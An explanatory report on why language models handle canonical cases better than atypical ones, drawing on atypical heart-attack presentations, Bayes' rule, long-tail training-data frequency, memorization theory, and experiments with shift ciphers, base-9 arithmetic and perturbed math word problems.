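# Why language models do better on canonical cases than on atypical ones

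## What is an atypical case?

Most people who have a heart attack feel pain or pressure in the chest. Medical students learn the disease from patients like a sixty-year-old man with crushing pressure behind the breastbone and an ache running down his left arm. A seventy-year-old woman who feels only nausea and fatigue may have the same disease. *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, a consensus statement from four heart associations (Mills, Newby and colleagues, 2026), lists chest pain as the most commonly reported symptom, but adds that some patients have no chest pain and only breathlessness, palpitations, nausea or vomiting. These patients are more likely to be diagnosed late and to die in hospital.

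Heart attacks without chest discomfort are atypical but not rare. *Absence of chest discomfort in type 1 NSTEMI patients* uses a registry of one common type of heart attack, in which roughly 80% of patients reported chest discomfort and 5 to 10% had neither chest discomfort nor breathlessness. *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction* describes an emergency registry in which 1.3% of patients with typical chest pain died in hospital, compared with 9.0% of those with no pain in the chest or upper abdomen. Late diagnosis probably explains only part of that difference, since painless heart attacks are also more common in older people and people with diabetes.

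The man with the crushing pain is a canonical case because he has the features people most often describe for his disease. The woman is an atypical case, one that lacks the usual features or has unexpected ones. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often handle canonical cases well and get atypical ones wrong in medicine, law and programming. The apparent size of this difference and its possible explanations depend a good deal on which cases one counts as atypical.

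### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes, for every word in its vocabulary, the probability that the word comes next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

The probabilities come from training. Developers feed the model an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and compare its prediction at each position with the word that follows. If the model gave that word probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. After each batch of text, the training procedure shifts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty. Over many passages, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities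 match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that 90 of every 100 passages beginning "the heart attack patient complained of" continue with chest pain, and two continue with nausea. The best predictions are then 0.90 for chest pain and 0.02 for nausea, even if the proportions among real patients are different.

A few facts appear very often in web text and most appear seldom, a pattern known as the long tail. A fact's expected influence on a model's parameters is proportional to how often it appears. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the consequences for uncommon knowledge.

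Training a model only to predict the next word teaches it to continue text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations and on people's judgments of which answers are better. Badhe and colleagues argue that this later training can make models even worse with uncommon knowledge, because the judgments come from a small dataset that mostly covers common topics.

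Developers give a reasoning model an additional kind of training, in which they reward it for reaching the right answer after writing out intermediate steps, typically on problems with checkable solutions. Most leading models since 2025 are reasoning models. The steps could well help with an unusual case, since the model can list the findings and compare each candidate answer with them. But the model could also use the steps to defend the answer that looked right at the start.

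### Three meanings of "atypical"

People use the word for at least three situations, and a model can fail in each of them for a different reason.

One kind of atypical case is a member of a rare category. In situs inversus, for example, the internal organs lie in mirror image, with the heart pointing right. The condition occurs in about 1 in 10,000 people (Mayer, Kalinowski et al., 2025, *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*). A person whose organs are all reversed is a typical example of this rare condition. If a model does badly on such a case, an obvious possible cause is that its training text contained little about the condition.

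A heart attack whose only symptoms are nausea and fatigue is an atypical case of a common category. Training text describes many heart attacks, but it may not have enough passages that lead from these symptoms to that diagnosis.

The third situation is a case that looks canonical but contains a decisive detail, a fact that rules out the default answer. The default answer is the one that usually goes with a problem's surface features. For example, a heavy smoker has crushing chest pain, but repeated blood tests show normal levels of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The default answer is a heart attack. But the definition in Mills and colleagues requires a troponin level that rises or falls, with at least one value above the normal limit, so this patient has something else. A model could reproduce that definition on request and still give the default answer. It would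 then be failing to apply the definition, and more training text about troponin might do little to help.

Medical research distinguished some of these before it involved language models. *Diagnostic difficulty and error in primary care* (Kostopoulou, Delaney and Munro, 2008) lists atypical presentation and very low prevalence as separate sources of difficulty. It also lists non-specific presentation, meaning symptoms that fit many diseases about equally well.

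Whether a case is atypical or an instance of a rare category depends on the question, however. A photograph of a hand with six fingers shows an instance of a rare category if the question is what the condition is called. If the question is how many fingers the hand has, the same photograph shows an atypical hand, and the extra finger is a decisive detail.

### What makes a case typical

*Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation* (Shikino, Shimizu and colleagues, 2024) uses a workable medical definition from Kostopoulou's review. An atypical presentation has "a shortage of prototypical features", and may also have features with unexpected values. Prototypical features are those that doctors see most often in patients with the disease, those of its advanced stages, or those that textbooks list. An unexpected value might be a normal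 cell count in the spinal fluid of someone with a herpes infection of the brain. Two physicians used this definition to sort 25 cases into four levels, from nearly typical to markedly atypical, and GPT-4's accuracy tended to fall as cases became more atypical.

The definition is loose, and the three kinds of prototypical feature need not coincide. In *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine*, Harada, Kawamura and colleagues (2025) complain that it covers too many cases and offers no way to grade them. They reviewed 56 papers on atypical presentations and diagnostic error, and only 34 gave any definition or measurement. Definitions differed even for heart attacks and closely related conditions. Some papers required only the absence of chest pain, one required symptoms such as weakness, fatigue or sweating instead, and another counted patients whose main complaint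 was throat discomfort. Harada and colleagues also describe what they call chameleon features, which are core features of some other disease. Their example is sudden confusion in a stroke patient. This addition seems important because a chameleon feature suggests a wrong diagnosis, while a missing symptom only weakens the case for the right one.

The word "prototypical" comes from the psychology of categories. For *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) asked 400 students to list the attributes of everyday items from six categories, such as furniture and fruit. Items that other people had rated as better examples of their category shared more attributes with the rest of it, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The five most typical pieces of furniture, including chairs and sofas, had 13 attributes in common, while the five least typical, including the vase and the telephone,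 had two. Rosch's later review, *Principles of Categorization*, reports that people also confirm faster that a typical member belongs to its category. They may call a penguin "technically" a bird, but they call a robin simply a bird. Some of these effects also appeared in made-up categories where experimenters showed every item equally often, so frequency alone doesn't explain typicality. Rosch warned against inferring from these results that people store a single prototype for each category. People judge typicality by degree, so "canonical" and "atypical" name the two ends of a scale.

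How typical a case is depends on whose cases set the standard. Mills and colleagues discourage calling heart attack symptoms "typical" or "atypical". Studies have found that, among patients being evaluated for a heart attack, women are more likely than men to have the symptoms doctors label atypical, and the label may delay diagnosis.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Some of the trouble with atypical cases would remain for a perfect reasoner, and Bayes' rule shows how much. The rule states how evidence *E* should change the odds between two hypotheses, *A* and *B*:

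$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which reflect how common *A* and *B* are before anyone looks at the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the evidence occurs with *A* than with *B*.

Suppose that one in ten patients with chest pain at some clinic is having a heart attack, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. A patient's pain spreads to the right arm. *Clinical Impact of Atypical Chest Pain and Diabetes Mellitus* cites a likelihood ratio of 4.7 for pain that spreads to the right arm or shoulder. The odds become 4.7 to 9, or a probability of about 34%. In a group where only one patient in a thousand is having a heart attack, the same symptom gives 4.7 to 999, which is less than half a percent. (Pain in the left arm, the textbook sign, has a ratio of only 2.3.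 A feature can be typical of a disease and still be weaker evidence for it than an untypical one.)

The three kinds of atypical case affect the formula differently. A rare category has low prior odds. In an atypical case of a common category, the evidence is improbable given the true answer, which lowers the likelihood ratio. A decisive detail is evidence that would hardly ever occur if the default answer were true, so it outweighs the default's prior odds even when the default is very common.

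*Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues, 2023) splits atypicality in a similar way for machine-learning classifiers. It defines the atypicality of a class *y* as −log *P*(*y*), and the atypicality of an input *x* as −log *P*(*x* | *y*) for whichever class makes *x* most probable. The woman with the painless heart attack may therefore not be an atypical input, because nausea and fatigue are quite ordinary in a stomach infection. Her case is atypical only for a heart attack, and measuring that requires setting *y* to the true diagnosis.

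This has an awkward consequence. If one in 200 people with only nausea and fatigue is having a heart attack, the most accurate single guess for all of them is "something else", and anyone who follows that policy will miss every heart attack in the group. A score of zero on those cases would then show no defect in reasoning. (A sensible doctor would order a heart tracing and a troponin test instead of guessing, but many tests of language models ask for a guess.)

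### The typicality gap and its rivals

This report examines the claim that models show a typicality gap, which is accuracy on canonical cases minus accuracy on atypical cases of comparable difficulty. Mayer and colleagues measured something similar using medical images instead of text. They matched each of 100 images of unusual anatomy with an image of ordinary anatomy and asked the same question about both. GPT-5 answered 79.9% of the questions correctly on ordinary anatomy and 43.9% on unusual anatomy, a gap of 36 percentage points. Across 25 models of that generation, the averages were 71% and 28%. A small gap can also result from low accuracy on ordinary cases. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, had a gap of only 7 points because its accuracy on the ordinary images was just 43.9%.

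The definition specifies "of comparable difficulty" because unusual cases may simply be harder for anyone. One way to check is to give people the same questions, and three medical students scored only about 8 points lower on the unusual images. Another is to look at the wrong answers. GPT-5 was wrong on about 56% of the unusual images and gave the answer for ordinary anatomy on 49%, so that answer made up roughly seven of every eight errors. If the images were simply harder, the errors should be more varied, although a question such as whether the heart points left or right has only one wrong answer.

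Unusual cases may also carry less information. If a patient has a heart attack without pain and the remaining symptoms fit several diseases equally well, the likelihood ratios are near 1 and the diagnosis depends mostly on the prior. Yuksekgonul and colleagues distinguish this kind of ambiguity from atypicality. An input can closely resemble the training examples of two classes at once, and low confidence is then correct. A fair comparison needs atypical cases that contain enough information to determine the answer.

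The correct answer to an atypical case may also be less certain, since experts can disagree about it and the official diagnosis may be wrong. How researchers choose their cases adds to the problem. Each of the 25 cases in Shikino and colleagues' study came with a record of the initial misdiagnosis, so doctors had already gotten these cases wrong, and a low score on them could reflect their difficulty as much as their atypicality.

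A paired test removes much of the effect of other differences between typical and atypical cases. It gives the model two versions of a case that differ only in a detail that changes the right answer, so length, topic and vocabulary stay nearly constant. If that detail is enough to determine the answer, both versions contain the necessary information and experts have little to disagree about. The altered version may still require an extra step of inference. It also resembles fewer passages in the training text, but the test has to keep that difference because it is one of the suspected causes of the model's worse performance on atypical cases.

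## How does frequency in training text affect accuracy?

A shift cipher moves every letter of a message a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Anyone who can undo a shift of 13 can undo a shift of 12 by counting back one letter fewer. In 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, decoded about half of ordinary sentences with a shift of 13 and almost none with a shift of 12. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted such failures from the fact that developers train language models to predict text. They expected that, even when a rule determines the answer, accuracy would depend on how common the task is, how probable the right answer is as a piece of text and, to a lesser degree, how probable the input is.

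The first effect follows directly from training, which adjusts a model more often for a task that turns up more often.

The effect of probable answers takes more explaining. A model favors the output that is most probable given the input. By Bayes' rule, that is the output with the largest value of *P*(input | output) × *P*(output), where the second factor is the probability of the output as a piece of text, whatever the question. If a rule fixes the answer, the first factor is zero for every output except the right one, and the second factor should make no difference. But a model learns the rule from examples, and learns it imperfectly. Several outputs then keep some probability, and the most ordinary piece of text among them has an advantage. (McCoy and colleagues do not suppose that models carry out this calculation. They expect only that a system trained on this problem will behave roughly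 as if it did.)

Having seen an input often in training should help when the model needs information it could have learned only from text about that input, such as a person's date of birth. It should help less when the model can apply a general rule, because a rule, once learned, should work on unfamiliar inputs too.

### Decoding a message by hand

With a shift of 13, "well" becomes "jryy". W is the 23rd letter of the alphabet, and 23 + 13 = 36, which is 10 past the end, so W becomes the tenth letter, J. E, the fifth letter, becomes the 18th, R, and L, the 12th, becomes the 25th, Y. With a shift of 12, each encoded letter is one place earlier, giving "iqxx". Decoding subtracts the shift instead of adding it.

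GPT-4 received a sentence encoded with a shift of 13, beginning "Jryy", and correctly decoded it as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer partly matches the original, since its first four words have the right lengths and "not" is correct. But "Wait" would be encoded as "Imuf", and the message began "Iqxx", so the second letter is enough to show that the answer is wrong. GPT-4 produced a fluent English sentence that loosely fits the code, much as the argument from Bayes' rule predicts.

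In web text, a cipher shift of 13 is over 100 times as common as a shift of 12, because people on internet forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. McCoy and colleagues tested all 25 possible shifts on 100 sentences from a news site. Each prompt named the shift and included a decoded example. GPT-4 got 82% right with a shift of 1, which writers often use to explain the idea, and 76% with a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used. It got only 2% right with a shift of 2, and less than 3% with every shift other than 1, 3 and 13. The difficulty of the shifts themselves is unlikely to explain why GPT-4 did so much better with 1 and 3 than with 2.

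GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 is by far the most common shift in the web text the researchers counted. They suggest that GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI has not published, may have contained a different mix of documents.

### Eleven tasks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The cipher was one of eleven tasks. Most of the others also have a simple rule that works equally well on common and uncommon material. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on the main comparisons.

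| Task | More frequent or probable version | Less frequent or probable version |
|---|---|---|
| Translate into Pig Latin | most common variant: 42% | rare variant: 23% |
| Form a word from letters of other words | first letters: 76% | second letters: 3% |
| Apply a formula to a number | 9/5 *x* + 32: 33% | 7/5 *x* + 31: 0% |
| Sort a list of words | alphabetical: 80% | reverse alphabetical: 32% |
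| Decode a shift of 13 | ordinary sentence as answer: 51% | scrambled words as answer: 13% |
| Put reversed words back in order | ordinary sentence as answer: 97% | improbable text as answer: 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | ordinary sentence as answer: 83% | improbable text as answer: 28% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | ordinary sentence as input: 21% | scrambled words as input: 11% |

The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the second has no special use. Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the opening consonants of a word to its end, and the variants differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel.

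To vary the probability of the answers, the researchers took news sentences such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", swapped in unlikely words to get "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and then shuffled the words in the middle. For the sorting task, they used numbers as a control. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order about equally often. When GPT-4 sorted numbers instead of words, it got 82% right in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

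In another experiment, the researchers predicted the wrong answers as well as the error rate. They changed one word in each sentence to a similar but odd one, so that a bridge "of their own" became a bridge "of their owl". With a shift of 13, "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy", so only the last letter differs. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the ordinary word more often than the right one. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has learned the cipher well enough that "bjy" is 18 times as probable when the word is "owl" as when it is "own". If "own" is 1,000 times as probable as "owl" at the end of that sentence, the odds still favor "own" by about 55 to 1. A model that had mastered the cipher would give "own" no chance of producing "bjy", so it wouldn't matter how common "own" was.

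The less a model has learned about a rule, the more its answers should resemble common text, and GPT-4's answers fit this prediction. It could hardly decode shift ciphers with a shift of 10, and its answers included the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy and a version of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog."

McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected models to fail, and asked for answers without intermediate steps. They claim that some versions are harder than others, not that models can't do the hard ones. Prompting the models to work through the cipher in steps raised their decoding accuracy substantially, but accuracy still peaked at shifts of 1, 3 and 13. A follow-up on o1, an early reasoning model, found much higher accuracy but some remaining sensitivity to probability. The researchers did not test people. Most people would probably also find reverse alphabetical order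 harder, so part of that difference may have little to do with text prediction. The differences between shifts seem harder to explain this way.

### Facts that few documents mention

Input probability had only a small effect on accuracy in most of the tasks, but dates of birth were an exception, as the argument predicts. GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the public figures who appear most often in web text and for 23% of those who appear least often. A birthday can't be worked out from a name, so a model without a search engine either has the date stored or makes one up.

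In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of relevant training documents. They used models with public training text, so they could count these documents. For the question of where Dante was born, for example, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of 2022, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten matching documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts are rough. When the researchers checked 300 documents by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

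Models do worse on questions about obscure facts, but not because the questions are confusing. Kandpal and colleagues tested people who could read the relevant text, and they were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training text. Models showed the same pattern when the researchers put the right Wikipedia paragraph in the prompt. These results don't show that people remember obscure facts well, since the people tested could look up the answers in the text.

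The researchers then trained two models with 4.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained one on a standard collection of web text and the other on the same collection after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on questions that had few. The second model also trained for fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, but the experiment is still good evidence that models can answer these questions because they trained on the relevant documents. It is weaker evidence about how much the number of documents matters, because deleting all of them doesn't show how much better a thousand are than ten.

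Kandpal and colleagues also found that accuracy on rare facts rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. They extended this trend and concluded that a BLOOM model would need over 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people on these questions, more than five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model had. Later results make that forecast look far too pessimistic.

### Why rare examples have to be memorized

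Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a mathematical argument that even a better learning method could not, in general, rely on extracting rules instead of storing rare examples one by one. The argument concerns classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples to put new ones into classes.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, some in close-up and some in the sky. If the frequencies of the subpopulations have a long tail, a training set of *n* examples will contain many of them only once. Some of these make up about one in *n* of all cases, and Feldman calls them atypical. Others, the outliers, are so rare that they will probably never appear again. Memorizing the label of an atypical example improves accuracy on later cases from the same subpopulation, while memorizing an outlier's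 label has almost no benefit. But a learner that has seen only one example of each cannot distinguish the two kinds, so it has to memorize both to get the atypical cases right.

A training example's memorization score is the probability that the classifier labels the example correctly when it is in the training set, minus the probability when it is left out. Researchers estimate these probabilities by training the classifier many times each way. A high score means that the classifier could not have predicted the label from the rest of the training set.

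The central theorem puts a price on failing to memorize. In its simplest form,

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times m,$$

where *m* is the expected number of examples that appear once in the training set and that the trained classifier still gets wrong. The factor τ₁ is the expected frequency of an item, given that it appeared exactly once. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 kinds of item and 50,000 training examples, in which the *i*-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the training examples are then the only one of their kind, and τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*. A classifier that got all of them wrong would lose 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points. With ten equally common labels, a guess is right a tenth of the time, so the loss is nearer 7 points. Even the best possible classifier makes about 15% errors here, because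 some test items belong to kinds that never appeared in training.

In Feldman's theory, atypical examples include odd members of common classes, such as a strangely written 3, as well as members of rare categories. Some of the evidence comes from privacy research, where developers deliberately stop a classifier from memorizing individual examples. Feldman cites two classifiers for photographed house numbers that scored 92.8% without this protection and 82.7% with it. In similar experiments, most of the protected classifiers' errors were on atypical examples and outliers.

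The argument assumes that a learner cannot infer the label of an unseen subpopulation from the others, and that learning one example improves predictions for the rest of its subpopulation. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes experimental support from images and text but says it is unclear how far the formal results extend to more typical datasets. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. Applying the theory to a chatbot is a further extrapolation, because a language model learns to continue text and may be able to infer a lot about a rare case from common ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can also combine rare examples it has memorized, which would make them useful beyond their own subpopulation.

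### Invented words and impossible events

*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) tested six models and 160 people on the plurals of invented nouns such as "sottle" in English, Spanish, Greek and Catalan. This is a version of the wug test, which psychologists designed to find out whether children know grammatical rules or have only memorized words. Excluding BERT, an older model that failed in every language, the models were about as accurate as people overall. ChatGPT-4, DeepSeek, Grok 3 and Mistral all got 100% in Spanish, where people averaged about 96%. A model that relied only on stored examples would fail on invented words, so the models that succeeded clearly had something like rules.

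The models did better in some languages than in others. They did worst in Catalan, whereas people did worst in English. The number of speakers of each language fit the models' results better than a score for its grammatical complexity did (the Akaike information criterion was 277.9 for speakers and 290.7 for complexity, and lower means a better fit). The most convincing comparison is between Spanish and Catalan, which have almost the same complexity score. The models were significantly less accurate in Catalan, which has about 8 million speakers, than in Spanish, which has about 488 million.

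But this is weak evidence about training text. The researchers assumed that languages with more speakers supply more of it, and they note that Catalan has an unusually strong online presence for its size. With only four languages, many other differences could produce the same ranking. Models also did better in Spanish than in English, which has far more speakers. This may be because some of the invented English words resembled nouns with irregular plurals (for "sungus", both people and models sometimes answered "sungi"). The best-fitting explanation combined both factors and predicted, oddly, that of two languages with similar numbers of speakers, models should do better in the more complex one.

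Language models can also have trouble telling unusual events from impossible ones, since both hardly ever appear in text. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that 35 models gave to pairs of sentences differing in one word. In one pair, either an explorer or a brake gives a car a parking ticket. An explorer could do this and a brake could not, but "brake" is closely related to cars. In pairs like this, where the impossible word suited the topic and the possible word did not, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. Models did much better when the possible event was also typical.

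Larger models did no better on the difficult pairs. In a family of ten models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, none rose above chance on them at any point in training, although accuracy on the easier pairs improved. Models were also more often right when the possible word was common, and more often wrong when the impossible word was common.

The test used only 154 pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin, and every impossible event involved a lifeless thing doing something only a living thing can do. The models were base models, trained only to predict text. A chatbot might correctly say that brakes don't issue parking tickets, yet still give a fairly high probability to a sentence saying they do. Even so, the result suggests that a sentence's low probability is a poor guide to whether the unusual event it describes could happen.

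### Stored facts that models fail to recall

The findings about facts are different for models with far more training. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated two reasons why a model might get a question wrong. Either it never stored the fact, or it stored the fact but failed to recall it. They used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the fact appears and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question in that context. They then asked about the fact without the article, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, a model might name the club where Oasis played its first gig but fail to say which band played its first gig at that club.

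GPT-5 and Gemini 3, the leading models of late 2025, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% without reasoning first. Popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage but often by more than 25 points in recall. When the models reasoned first, they recalled 40 to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly.

Part of the difference between storage and recall comes from the scoring. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either storage task, but it counted as known only if the model passed all four questions. Popular and obscure facts were scored the same way, so the scoring can't easily explain the difference between them. These models, then, have usually stored an obscure fact but can produce it only in the right context. Kandpal and colleagues could not have detected this, because they measured only whether the answer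 was right.

Frequency still predicts errors on harder material. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 38 models recalled scholarly references, automatically checking more than 8,900 of them. Recall quality followed an S-shaped curve in a weighted sum of two quantities, the logarithm of the model's size and the amount of training text on the topic. These two quantities explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and 74 to 94% within single families. On such a curve, rarity makes little difference where recall is near its ceiling and much more in the middle. A very large model can therefore have almost no gap between common and rare items on familiar trivia, but a wide gap on specialized literature.

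### Is frequency the cause?

Smith and colleagues' results are correlational, as are most of the others. Facts that come up often may also be described more clearly, or be connected to more facts from which a model could infer them. To show that frequency itself matters, researchers have to change the training text and keep everything else the same, as Kandpal and colleagues did when they deleted documents.

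*Rewriting History* (2025) describes a more targeted experiment, in which researchers added or removed documents relevant to particular test facts and tracked the effect during training. Adding documents consistently helped models learn the facts, and removing them consistently hurt. But models failed to learn some facts despite the extra documents, and learned others even after the researchers had removed the relevant documents they could find. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), researchers gave already trained models extra training on short statements about people, varying how often each person appeared with a given keyword. When a later question offered two candidates, the models shifted toward the person who had appeared more often with the keyword. The effect was about ten times as strong in a Ministral model as in a Llama model, but went in the same direction in both.

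These experiments are good evidence that frequency causes some of the errors on facts. None of them varied how often a task appears in training text, so the evidence on ciphers and Pig Latin is still correlational, although few other explanations fit the jagged pattern across the 25 shifts.

Accuracy also depends on how varied the descriptions of a fact are and how regularly they recur during training, not only on how many documents mention it. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reviews experiments with artificial training text in which models could answer questions about a fact only if they had seen it in several different wordings. It also describes a study that inserted made-up facts during training. Each exposure raised the probability of the fact a little, and the gain faded unless the fact came up again. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks the facts that models learn and forget between stages of training,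 also finds that models recall frequent facts better. Atypical cases may have both less varied descriptions and longer gaps between them. Websites and textbooks describe crushing chest pain in many different ways, while a heart attack with only nausea and fatigue gets fewer descriptions, spaced further apart in training.

Frequency can also matter after training, as Badhe and colleagues explain. They divide uncommon knowledge into four kinds: minority languages and dialects, the cultures of places with little presence online, specialized fields, and facts that are either very recent or old and seldom discussed. They trace how models lose this knowledge at each stage. Before training starts, a program splits rare names into more fragments than common ones, which makes the rare names harder to learn. Inside the model, common facts can interfere with rare ones because they share space.

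The last loss of atypical cases occurs when the program picks its words. Many programs keep only the most probable words, up to a combined probability such as 0.9, and discard the rest. If 90 of every 100 passages about heart attack patients mention chest pain, and a model correctly assigns "chest pain" a probability of 0.9, then with that cutoff it would write "chest pain" every time.

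## Why do familiar-looking problems draw familiar answers?

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins described experiments in which people had to measure out water with three jars. In one problem, the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units and the goal was 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice. After several problems with the same solution, people were given jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a goal of 20. The practiced method still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but it is much quicker to fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3. Many people used the long method anyway. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a goal of 25, the long method gives 42 and only the short one works, but some people never found it.

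In the Einstellung effect, named after a German word for a mental set, people stick to a practiced solution when the problem calls for another. Everyone in Luchins's experiments could presumably subtract 3 from 28, so those who failed didn't lack the knowledge. In *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (2025), Kim, Podlasek and colleagues tested language models for a similar effect, using medical questions whose familiar wording suggests a wrong answer.

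If models show this effect, rarity in training text can't fully explain their errors. A model could know everything it needs for an atypical case and still get it wrong, because the surface features trigger the default answer and the model gives too little weight to the decisive detail.

### A toy model of underweighted evidence

A small change to Bayes' rule illustrates the idea, though it isn't meant to describe what a language model computes. Taking logarithms turns the product in the rule into a sum, and a weight *b* then controls how much the evidence counts:

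$$\text{log odds} = \text{log prior odds} + b \times \text{log likelihood ratio}$$

With *b* = 1, this is Bayes' rule. Suppose that 5 of every 100 patients with certain symptoms have an unusual disease and the other 95 have a common one, and that a test gives a result 100 times as likely in the unusual disease. At full weight (*b* = 1), the result raises the odds of the unusual disease from 5:95 to 500:95, a probability of 84%. At half weight (*b* = 0.5), it multiplies the odds by only 10 (the square root of 100), and the probability is 34%. The common disease becomes the more probable diagnosis once *b* falls below about 0.64.

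| | *b* = 1 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result favors the unusual disease 100 to 1: probability of the unusual disease | 84% | 34% | 5% |
| Result favors the common disease 100 to 1: probability of the common disease | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

The second row shows the canonical case, where the prior and the evidence agree. Even a reasoner that ignored the evidence would choose the right diagnosis there, so a test with only canonical cases can't detect underweighting of the evidence.

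A single wrong answer doesn't show that *b* is low, either, because a reasoner could give the evidence full weight but exaggerate the prior. If it treated odds of 1 to 19 as 1 to 361, for example, it would give the unusual disease only a 22% chance. To tell these two errors apart, researchers have to vary the default and the evidence independently.

### Arithmetic in base 9

Early experiments changed the rules of a task instead of the details of a case. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) created "counterfactual tasks" by altering a basic assumption in each of 11 tasks that models could do. One was addition in base 9, which has no digit for nine, so "10" means nine and 27 + 62 = 100. Carrying works the same way as in ordinary arithmetic.

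When GPT-4 worked step by step, it got 98% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 39% in base 9. Misunderstanding the instruction explains little of this gap, since 90% of the time GPT-4 could give the number that follows a given one in base 9. Its accuracy at working out objects' coordinates from compass directions fell from 98% to 9% when the researchers rotated the map by 180 degrees, although it always stated the new directions correctly when asked. Its accuracy on logic problems fell less, from 99% to 83%, when the premises contradicted common sense.

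These results fit the Einstellung effect, but they also fit a lack of practice. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 (60% and 74%), which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11 (39% and 57%), which are closer to base 10 but rarer. Being able to count in base 9 also doesn't guarantee much skill at adding in it. After 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88%, so lack of practice was at least part of the problem. Accuracy in base 10 was still higher, at 99.9% under the same conditions.

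Wu and colleagues found that sums that were harder in base 10 were also harder in other bases. They took this as a sign that some of the skill carries over, and did not conclude that GPT-4 was merely reciting. All four models they tested date from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. A more lasting problem with the method is that a low score on a counterfactual task doesn't show whether the model used the familiar procedure or carried out the unfamiliar one badly.

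### Changing the numbers and changing the method

The results of a well-known experiment with school mathematics are similarly ambiguous. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 word problems from a popular test into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, scored 87% on the originals and 79% on the new versions. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%, and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 96% to 93%.

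Critics objected that Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated each model's score on the 100 original problems as exact, although that score is also subject to chance. With a test that allows for chance in both sets of problems, the drops were not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their assumptions but concede that this result follows from the critics'. In any case, the familiar method still works with new numbers, so the experiment can detect memorized answers, but a model that always applied the familiar method would pass.

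The same researchers also added irrelevant clauses to problems, which had much larger effects. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on such problems was 77% for o1-preview and 63% for GPT-4o. School problems seldom mention a number that the solution doesn't need, so using every number is a familiar method. The errors suggest that models give a detail the role it usually has, even when that gives it too much weight, as it did here, or too little.

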